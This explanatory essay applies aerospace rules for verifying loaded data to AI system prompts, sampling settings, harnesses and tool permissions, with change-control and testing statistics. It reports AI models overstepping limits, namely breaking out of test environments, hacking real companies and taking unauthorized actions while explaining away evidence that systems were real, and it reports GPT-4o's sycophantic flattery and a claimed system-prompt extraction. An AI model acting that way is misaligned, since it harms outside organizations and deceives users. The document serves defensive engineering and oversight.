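NASA's current software requirements, NPR 7150.2D, took effect in March 2022 and expire in March 2027 (NASA, 2022). Requirement 4.5.13 requires project managers to develop acceptance tests for "loaded or uplinked data, rules, and code" that affect the software's behavior. NASA introduced this requirement in the previous revision, for Class A and B software only, and kept its wording in the current one (NASA, *SWE-193*).

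DO-178C helps engineers decide whether they can check data without retesting the program. NASA requires tests of whatever is loaded, even if the program hasn't changed. A rule like NASA's would have given the Centaur's managers a clear reason to ask who had tested the constants on the flight tape.

However, the requirement does not specify how realistic the test must be. A manager might have accepted the bit comparison that Analex performed, which had the wrong constant on both sides. The word "rules" is also useful for AI models, because a system prompt consists largely of rules that someone loads into a running system.

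### Three numbers and a text

The table applies DO-178C's conditions by analogy to two kinds of spaceflight data and two AI settings, none of which the standard covers.

| Condition | Shuttle I-load | Centaur filter constant | Temperature | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program handles every valid file | Usually, but not in the first STS-28 load | Yes, if "valid" includes the filter's steady gain | Yes, for the sampling software | No |
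| It is robust to invalid files | Where somebody has set limits | Not tested by this error, which was within the allowed range | Yes, with a simple check | For length and format, but not meaning |
| Engineers can verify all the resulting behavior | Largely, with simulated flights | Largely, with simulations that use the real constants | For token probabilities, but not for all the text | No |
| The records allow separate management | Yes | In principle, but they were poor in 1999 | Yes | Yes |

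The Shuttle program used each I-load in a known calculation, and each I-load had an owner, so it was useful to check the values separately from the program. But the guidance failure in the first STS-28 load shows that the program did not handle every valid file correctly, and NASA could not test every combination of about 10,050 values. Because the program had undiscovered faults, NASA was right to run simulated flights with the final load as well as check the data separately.

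Honeywell's program for the Centaur correctly applied the filter to whatever constants it received. If engineers had defined a valid constant only by its range, the mistyped −0.1992476 would have been valid, and the program would have counted as correct even though it removed the roll rate. DO-178C's requirement for consistent values suggests a better definition, such as requiring a steady gain between 0.99 and 1.01, which would exclude the mistyped constant.

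Engineers can thoroughly test how sampling software handles a temperature setting. They can check that it accepts numbers from 0 to 2, treats 0 as a special case, and rejects −1 or a word. They can also calculate the correct probabilities for any set of scores and compare them with the software's.

Predicting the text is harder because the scores depend on the weights and on everything in the prompt. Tests at the lowest and highest temperatures don't even show what happens between them. Suppose a user makes a harmful request. The most likely first token begins a refusal, and the second most likely, whose score is 1 point lower, begins a harmful answer. Another 1,000 tokens, each scoring 10 points below the first, begin nonsense.

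| Temperature | Refusal | Harmful answer | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3 percent | 0.7 percent | Almost 0 |
| 1.0 | 71 percent | 26 percent | 3 percent |
| 2.0 | 12 percent | 7 percent | 81 percent |

The harmful answer is most likely at the middle setting, so an engineer who tested only 0.2 and 2.0 would underestimate the danger. At a temperature of 1.0, each seed has a 74 percent chance of missing the harmful answer, so a test with five independent seeds would miss it about 22 percent of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22).

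These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that a valid temperature does not guarantee a stable refusal. Before changing the temperature, an operator should therefore test the model's refusals at the new value with several seeds.

Engineers can define a valid system prompt as, for example, readable text of no more than 5,000 characters, and the program will process any such prompt without crashing. But the instructions that contributed to Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025 also fit this definition. To exclude them, engineers would have to define validity by how a prompt makes the model behave, which is what they are trying to find out.

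A model's behavior is hard to verify partly because there are so many possible prompts, but also because no known formula connects its behavior on one prompt to its behavior on another with a few different words. A single 64-bit number can also have more values than anyone could test, but engineers can trust a program with untested values when a formula connects them to the tested ones, as it does in the engine controller's table.

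A prompt's effect also depends on the model's weights and on what the user writes, whereas the Centaur's filter constants multiplied known quantities. Engineers can test a prompt with 10,000 user messages and still miss one that causes a problem.

This also limits the alternative that DO-178C offers, which is that the program and data should be verified together when separate verification isn't justified. Developers can do this with a prompt just by running the model, which takes far less time than a Shuttle simulation campaign. But the tests still leave out most of the messages that users might send, so they give only a statistical estimate for the kinds of messages tested.

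Separate records are the easiest of the four conditions for a prompt to meet, because a prompt can be kept as a text file with its own history. Zhong and colleagues also describe an *embedded* data file, which has the same part number as the program and is certified as part of it. A developer could likewise give a model and its prompt one identifier and test them as a unit. This would suit a product with one fixed prompt better than a model for which thousands of businesses write their own prompts.

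Aviation has a strict rule for data that customers may change freely. According to the Forum's 2020 paper, the data must not be able to adversely affect safety, the crew's workload or any protection mechanism, among other things. System prompts would often fail that test, because some companies, including xAI, use them as a safeguard.

### Small edits and a new model version

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the distinction between numbers and prompts, though it does not suggest that every edit is dangerous. For example, Anthropic's instruction to limit the length of Claude Code's replies passed several weeks of tests before a wider set of evaluations revealed a small drop in performance. The first tests were not enough to establish all the effects the instruction would have on Claude Code's behavior.

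The same case shows why a prompt's test results don't carry over to another model. Anthropic wrote the instruction for Opus 4.7 but also gave it to two older models. A company that releases new weights and keeps the old prompt has the same problem, because the evidence about the prompt comes from a different model. In aviation, a substantially new program would also need new evidence that it handles every valid file.

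The changes to Grok had less predictable effects than a change to the mass in the simple burn formula, where a larger mass always gives a longer burn. Updates to Grok, mostly short prompt edits according to The Decoder, moved some answers in the New York Times survey to the right and others to the left. An instruction to be "politically incorrect" does not reliably move answers in one direction. But the survey followed a public product as it changed, so it is weaker evidence about any one edit than an experiment that changed only the prompt.

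Even unchanged settings can give different results, as the 1,000 answers about Feynman showed. A team comparing two prompts should therefore run each several times, or it may mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

### One model, two scores

The software around a model can also affect its test results. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. It presents each situation, passes on the model's actions, and controls which earlier information the model can use. Suppose that a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and that it solves 60 out of 100 with one harness and 90 with another. (These numbers are invented.)

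The weights are the same in both tests, but the first harness deletes the oldest moves when the record gets too long, while the second replaces them with a summary. If the model discovered a rule 50 moves ago, it could have to discover it again under the first harness.

Reporting only the model's name and one of these scores leaves out information readers need. A harness that works the same way for every model is better for comparing models, while one designed for a single model gives better evidence of what that model can do. Neither score necessarily predicts how the model will perform in a product that uses another harness.

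We would learn less about prompts and temperatures from such a comparison. A harness includes code as well as settings, and if two harnesses differ in several ways, we cannot tell from the scores alone how much each difference contributed.

A harness that lets a model complete more tasks may also let it complete more harmful ones. A developer could therefore underestimate the risk if it tests for dangerous abilities with a basic harness and then releases the model with a better one.

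### Restoring some of the conditions

A system prompt is hard to verify partly because developers usually leave so much open. They can restrict some of it, and for narrow products this may be enough to make separate checks useful.

A bank could write a narrow prompt template with two blanks, for account type and language. With four account types and five languages, there are only 20 possible prompts. The bank can test all 20 and have ordinary software reject any other entry before it reaches the model. The condition on invalid files then holds again. Testing every prompt also meets much of the condition on valid files, because no one has to guess how the model will handle an untested prompt.

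Customers can still ask anything, so the bank still cannot verify all the behavior. The benefit disappears if any blank in the template accepts free text. A field labeled "special instructions", for example, would make the template an open prompt again.

**Constrained outputs.** The sampling software can block every token that would break a required format. Suppose a model sorts loan applications and may answer only "approve", "refer" or "decline". The program that receives the answer then has three possible inputs, and engineers can test it with all of them. The conditions on valid and invalid files therefore apply again to the receiving program.

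For the model, it guarantees the form of the answer but not that the answer is right. Suppose that, before the constraint, the model gives the three permitted words probabilities of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 percent. It assigns the other 99.9 percent to different text, such as a statement that the application is unreadable. After the software blocks everything else, the probabilities become

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 60 percent

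for "approve", 30 percent for "refer" and 10 percent for "decline". An unreadable application would probably produce a valid-looking approval. Developers can reduce this risk by adding an answer such as "cannot tell" and testing whether the model uses it when it should.

The argument for separate verification is strongest for **fixed tool permissions**. A permission list is a small, structured file, and ordinary software enforces it. With 10 tools, each switched on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, so engineers could test the enforcement software with every one. That software and its list can meet all four conditions. If the list turns off file deletion, no prompt wording or user message should be able to turn it on, provided that every request passes through the software and the model cannot edit the list.

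This is similar to the workstation that fixed part of a dangerous Shuttle command so that operators couldn't enter a different code. The control works because it does not depend on predicting what the operator, or here the model, will do.

The model can still misuse the tools it has. For example, a model permitted to read private files and send email could send a private file to the wrong person. Developers therefore have to consider combinations of tools, some of which are most simply handled by removing one permission or requiring a person to approve the action.

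A product that uses all three restrictions can have a fixed set of prompts, a short list of outputs and a firm limit on its actions. It may still produce the wrong output, but engineers can work out in advance the worst that each output could do. A general assistant loses much of its usefulness under such restrictions. Permissions are the most practical restriction for a general assistant, because they can limit the damage from a bad prompt without limiting what users may ask.

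## Controlling changes to prompts and settings

Fixed permissions limit what a bad prompt can do, but a company still has to decide who may edit the prompt, what evidence an edit needs, and how to undo it. Shuttle engineers settled the same questions for their I-loads, and most of their controls would carry over to a serving configuration with little effort. Testing with the final data is the exception, because a model's replies vary from run to run and its worst failures can be very rare.

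### The Shuttle controls and their AI equivalents

| Shuttle control | AI equivalent | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | One person answers for each prompt, setting and permission | Lines left over from another model or product | Effects the owner did not foresee |
| Approved value | A second person approves the exact text and numbers, and the servers reject anything else | Unapproved edits, like Grok's in February and May 2025 | Innocent-looking wording with harmful effects |
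| Independent build | Two separate programs assemble the model's full instructions from the approved parts | Faults in the software that assembles them | Errors in the approved parts, which both programs use |
| Test with the final data | Engineers run the model with the complete configuration on ordinary and hostile conversations | Bad effects common enough to appear in the test | Rare failures, and situations the test leaves out |
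| Comparison of what is loaded | Software compares the live prompt, settings and access rights with the approved ones | Extra text, old settings, wrong permissions | A bad configuration that somebody approved |
| List of values that may change late | Staff may make only a few tested changes in an emergency | Improvised edits under pressure | Emergencies that no change on the list fits |

Comparing prompts is a little harder than comparing two Shuttle tapes, because a model's input also contains text that varies between conversations, such as the date and the customer's messages. Software can compare the fixed part exactly and check the rest against a template. To check the fixed part quickly on every request, it can compare *hashes*, short values calculated from the text that almost certainly differ if even one character does.

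The independent build is probably the least useful of the six. The Shuttle's contractors processed about 10,050 values with complicated tools, whereas many system prompts are a single text file. A second build makes sense mainly when software puts the prompt together from several sources, as xAI's did in July 2025.

A business that rents a model can apply these controls only to its own part of the configuration. When Anthropic misrouted requests in 2025, a customer that compared its prompts with the approved copies every hour would have found nothing wrong. Running a small, fixed set of test conversations every day would probably have missed the fault too, because less than 1 percent of requests were misrouted at first.

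### One edit from proposal to rollback

Suppose a retailer's assistant answers questions about orders and can issue refunds of up to $50. Customers complain that it asks too many questions, so an employee proposes a new line for the system prompt: "If a customer is upset, solve the problem in your first reply."

The prompt's owner records what the new line is for, which model and product it applies to, and what result would make her withdraw it. A second person then approves the whole prompt with the new line in place. If that person approved only a description of the edit, the deployed text could differ from what was approved.

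Next, engineers test the complete configuration, including the refund tool. In 500 simulated conversations with upset customers, the assistant issues 30 refunds without looking up the order, compared with 5 before the edit. There is nothing about refunds in the new line, but a refund is a quick way to solve a problem in one reply. The owner changes the line to "If a customer is upset, look up the order, then offer a solution in the same reply." Because the wording has changed, the second person has to approve it and the engineers have to repeat the test. This time the assistant issues 4 refunds without looking up the order.

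The retailer releases the edit to 1 percent of its conversations. Software compares the live prompts with the approved one and finds that the new line also appears in the company's email assistant, because both products read the same file. The chat tests could not have revealed this applicability error.

The first stage of a release can miss rare failures. With 20,000 conversations a day, 1 percent is only 200. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has an 18 percent chance of appearing in those 200. If the retailer expands the release to 10 percent for a day, the chance rises to about 86 percent for that day. Staff also have to recognize the failure, which is easier if the owner has written down what to look for.

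Three weeks later, the retailer gives the assistant a tool for changing delivery addresses. Customers start complaining about refunds, and a manager wants the old prompt back. But nobody has tested the old prompt with the address tool, and the prompt has no instructions on when to use that tool. Restoring a prompt that once worked can therefore create an untested combination. The retailer should either restore the old tool list along with the prompt, even though customers lose the address tool for a while, or keep testing the previous prompt whenever it adds a tool.

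### How many test runs a change needs

In the refund example, the failure rate rose sixfold, so 500 conversations were plenty. Small changes are much harder to detect. If a model succeeds with probability p₁ before an edit and p₂ after it, the number of runs needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when the edit has no effect, counting both apparent improvements and apparent declines. The 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size.

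| Success rate before | Success rate after | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 70 percent | About 290 |
| 80 percent | 77 percent | About 2,900 |
| 80 percent | 79 percent | About 25,600 |

With only 300 runs per version, a team would have about a 14 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 77 percent. Its report that the edit made "no significant difference" would be accurate but would provide almost no evidence against a fall of that size.

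Suppose each run takes five minutes and costs 50 cents (an invented price), and the company can do 100 at a time. Comparing 80 with 77 percent would then take about five hours and cost $2,900. A large developer could afford this for every edit. A small business that adjusts its prompt twice a week probably couldn't, and should save such tests for edits that affect money, private data or safety. Running both versions on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task can reduce the number of runs needed.

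More evaluations mean more false alarms. If an edit has no effect on behavior and a team runs 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The team should repeat any evaluation that raises an alarm, using new runs, before drawing a conclusion, though it can withdraw the edit in the meantime.

When testing for rare failures, a team usually hopes to see none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 30,000 runs, that chance is 5 percent when p is about 1 in 10,000. Seeing no failures in 30,000 runs therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is below roughly 1 in 10,000. Using the same invented figures, those runs would take 25 hours and cost $15,000.

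This holds only if the runs are independent. Suppose a team takes 1,000 conversations and generates 30 replies to each. If all 30 replies to a conversation always pass or fail together, the team has only 1,000 independent results, and the limit is about 1 in 330. The result also applies only to the kinds of conversations in the test.

### Test environments left open to the internet

Some configuration errors are far easier to find by inspecting the configuration than by watching the model. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had gained access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had built the test environments.

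Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines had mistakenly been given a live connection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July.

The companies divide the responsibility differently. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) likewise attributes Google's case to a misconfiguration by its testing partner. Anthropic called the cause a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. It said both could have checked the connections and logs more carefully, and that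 it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available", but adds that some realistic tests need controlled access. It is unclear from the accounts whether Irregular's engineers left the connection open by mistake, which would be a transfer error, or thought Anthropic wanted it open, which would mean the two companies had approved different values. An error got through on the Titan, too, partly because each organization misunderstood what the other was doing.

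Irregular traces the matter to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. If several scenarios had the same wrong setting, disabling one would not be enough to fix the problem.

**A test of the connection**

Anthropic found the problem in 6 of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, engineers would need about 70,000 independent runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem at least once. A test of 30,000 runs would miss it about 28 percent of the time. These figures are rough because the runs Anthropic reviewed were not independent: 4 of the 6 affected runs used the same scenario.

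Before the first run, a program inside the test environment could instead have tried to connect to a harmless outside address. The attempt should have failed, but it would have succeeded within seconds, and the engineers would have known that the environment did not match the prompt. Rereading the approved prompt would not have revealed this, because the error was in the machines.

The prompt also stated as a fact something that depended on a separate setting. Picka and Glenn's objection to derived I-loads applies here, because somebody has to keep the prompt and the setting consistent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company now tells its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still makes sense if somebody leaves the connection open, although a model may not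 follow it.

Anthropic also asks partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen. For its own evaluations, it built a classifier (a program that sorts events into categories) that blocks an action if it detects an attempt to escape or unexpected internet access. Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and plans to document each setup with its customers and check it again before each run. Google's head of security engineering said that Irregular had changed its testing processes, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

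The checks should cover more than the network. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that a second setting in this environment was also wrong and kept the model from ending an impossible task, which it tried to do eight times. A connection test would have caught only the open network.

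Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first review missed this incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from environments with internet access. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while gathering records for an outside evaluator. After finding the fourth incident there, it searched roughly 481 million transcripts for further cases, using Claude to examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no others as serious. A reliable record of each run's access settings would probably have made much of this search unnecessary.

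**Failures that a configuration check would not prevent**

Correct settings would not have prevented every incident that summer. In a separate case involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In another, a Claude model took unauthorized actions after the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Both environments would have passed a check against their approved settings.

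Anthropic also accepts that its models' behavior contributed. It says they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to complete a task. One model did stop after recognizing that its target was real. This is weak evidence that newer models are safer, because there were only a few incidents and they involved several different models. Even if newer models are safer, the connection is still worth checking, because the check takes very little effort.

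Irregular's customers also have reason to check the settings it supplies. A shared supplier can spread one wrong setting to several developers, just as one wrong mission figure could have reached both of the Shuttle's flight programs. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) notes that top AI companies rely on the same startup. Griffin and Metz report that OpenAI had an incident in the same Irregular evaluation as Anthropic, separate from the Hugging Face case.

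### What developers do now

Developers commonly let business customers *pin* a model, which means requesting a particular dated version instead of the latest one. Pinning protects customers from unexpected changes to the weights, but it would not have protected them from Anthropic's serving faults in 2025, which arose in the software around the model.

A pinned version gives more assurance than a model's public name that the weights will stay the same. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of the model's launch there. Each update involved further training, which changed the weights but not the name.

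Versions of a model with the same name can also have different safeguards. The Claude Opus 4.7 that Anthropic tested in Irregular's environment lacked the misuse filters and monitoring of the public version. Anthropic's August post states this difference more clearly for two other products. Customers use Claude Fable 5 with safeguards, while selected partners can use Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. A safety result for one configuration should not count as evidence for the other, even when they share weights. A *system card*, the report that a developer publishes with a major model, should therefore state the safeguards, prompt, tools and sampling settings used for each result.

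The few developers that publish their system prompts can make them much more useful by dating them. A user who notices a change in a model's answers can then check whether the prompt changed that day.

OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o describes the company's release process in unusual detail. Engineers ran automated evaluations, experts tried the model by hand, and a small number of users received it in a trial. The evaluations looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI still released the update over two days.

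The updated model turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. A staged release gives early warning only of problems that somebody measures, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The user trial could not make up for this, because people often like flattery.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would let concerns about behavior block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", so it promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

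Anthropic has tried something close to a frozen baseline in training. In April 2026, it stopped all changes, for about a month, to the environments in which it trains its production models. Staff tested and repaired the environments, and each repaired one had to pass a new review before use. They found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. The review was imperfect because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors. A freeze still gives reviewers time to catch up, which Anthropic needed because it had been creating environments faster than it could check them.

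### What the law requires when only the configuration changes

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may comply in other ways, and the Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

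Developers who sign the code agree to run quick evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They choose these points and must justify them. The code suggests basing them on factors such as who has access to the model, how much computing power it uses to answer, and what it can do with its tools. A configuration change can therefore call for a new evaluation even if the weights stay the same.

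A full risk assessment is due before release, and again if the reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. Measure 7.6 of the code lists additional tools and more computing power as examples of changes that could invalidate those reasons, if they materially change what the model can do. An ordinary prompt edit would rarely require a new assessment.

The code requires developers to include the system prompt in the report they give to the EU's AI Office, according to a measure quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025). This helps regulators only if developers update the report. If a company edits its prompt every week, the regulators' copy could soon be out of date.

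California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The biggest companies must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, and they must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law has no specific rule for prompts or sampling settings, so an edited prompt would require a new report only if it made the model a substantially modified version, which the developer would initially decide.

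Under both sets of rules, as under xAI's 2026 framework, a developer has to judge whether a change is important before knowing what it will do. A better rule would require a short automated evaluation after every prompt edit and a deeper one if the results were worrying. The EU code already lets developers work this way, because they can make a prompt edit one of their trigger points.

### When a fast edit is safer

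Careful testing delays the fix when a product is already doing harm. NASA could postpone a Shuttle launch, but a chatbot keeps answering users while its engineers investigate. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The prompt edit took effect well before the rollback was complete.

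The public learned the wording from a leak. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the change, and Willison published a comparison. The old prompt told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. Three months later, xAI blamed Grok's behavior on a similar instruction to match a post's tone.

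OpenAI's explanations differed somewhat. An employee quoted by Willison wrote that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found an antidote. OpenAI later blamed a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both explanations may be right, but the decision to restore the old model suggests that OpenAI did not trust the prompt edit to fix the whole problem. The company says the edit quickly removed much of the harm but gives no measurements.

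Whether to edit at once or test first depends on a few quantities. Let H be the number of harmful replies per hour, T the hours that proper testing would take, and s the share of harmful replies that the edit would prevent if it worked. Let q be the chance that the edit backfires, B the extra harmful replies per hour if it does, and d the hours before staff notice and undo it. In this simplified model, the fast edit is better if

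(1 − q) × s × H × T > q × B × d

In an invented example with H = 1,000, T = 24, s = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the left side is 10,800. If a bad edit adds 2,000 harmful replies an hour and staff undo it within 3 hours, the right side is 600, and the company should edit immediately. If nobody notices for five days, the right side rises to 24,000, and the company should test first. Good monitoring therefore limits the damage from mistakes and also makes quick repairs safer to attempt.

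The formula counts all harmful replies equally, which can be misleading. An edit intended to stop flattery should be delayed if there is even a small chance that it would make an assistant send money to the wrong person.

By this standard, OpenAI's Sunday edit was probably a good decision. Millions of people were using the faulty model, the company could undo the edit quickly, and staff were watching closely. Changing a prompt's wording in an emergency is still riskier than switching off a tool or a whole feature, because the effects are harder to predict. When xAI disabled Grok's replies on X in July 2025, it didn't have to work out how the model would react to another instruction.

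Companies can prepare for such decisions. The Shuttle's launch-day uplinks could be quick because engineers had spent years testing the process and had decided in advance which values could change. An AI company could likewise keep a short list of tested emergency measures, such as disabling individual tools, returning to the last complete configuration, or taking the product offline. If an emergency requires new wording in the prompt, two people could approve a temporary edit that expires after, say, 72 hours unless it passes the usual tests. The company would also need to decide in advance what happens when the edit expires, because automatically restoring the old prompt could bring back the original problem.
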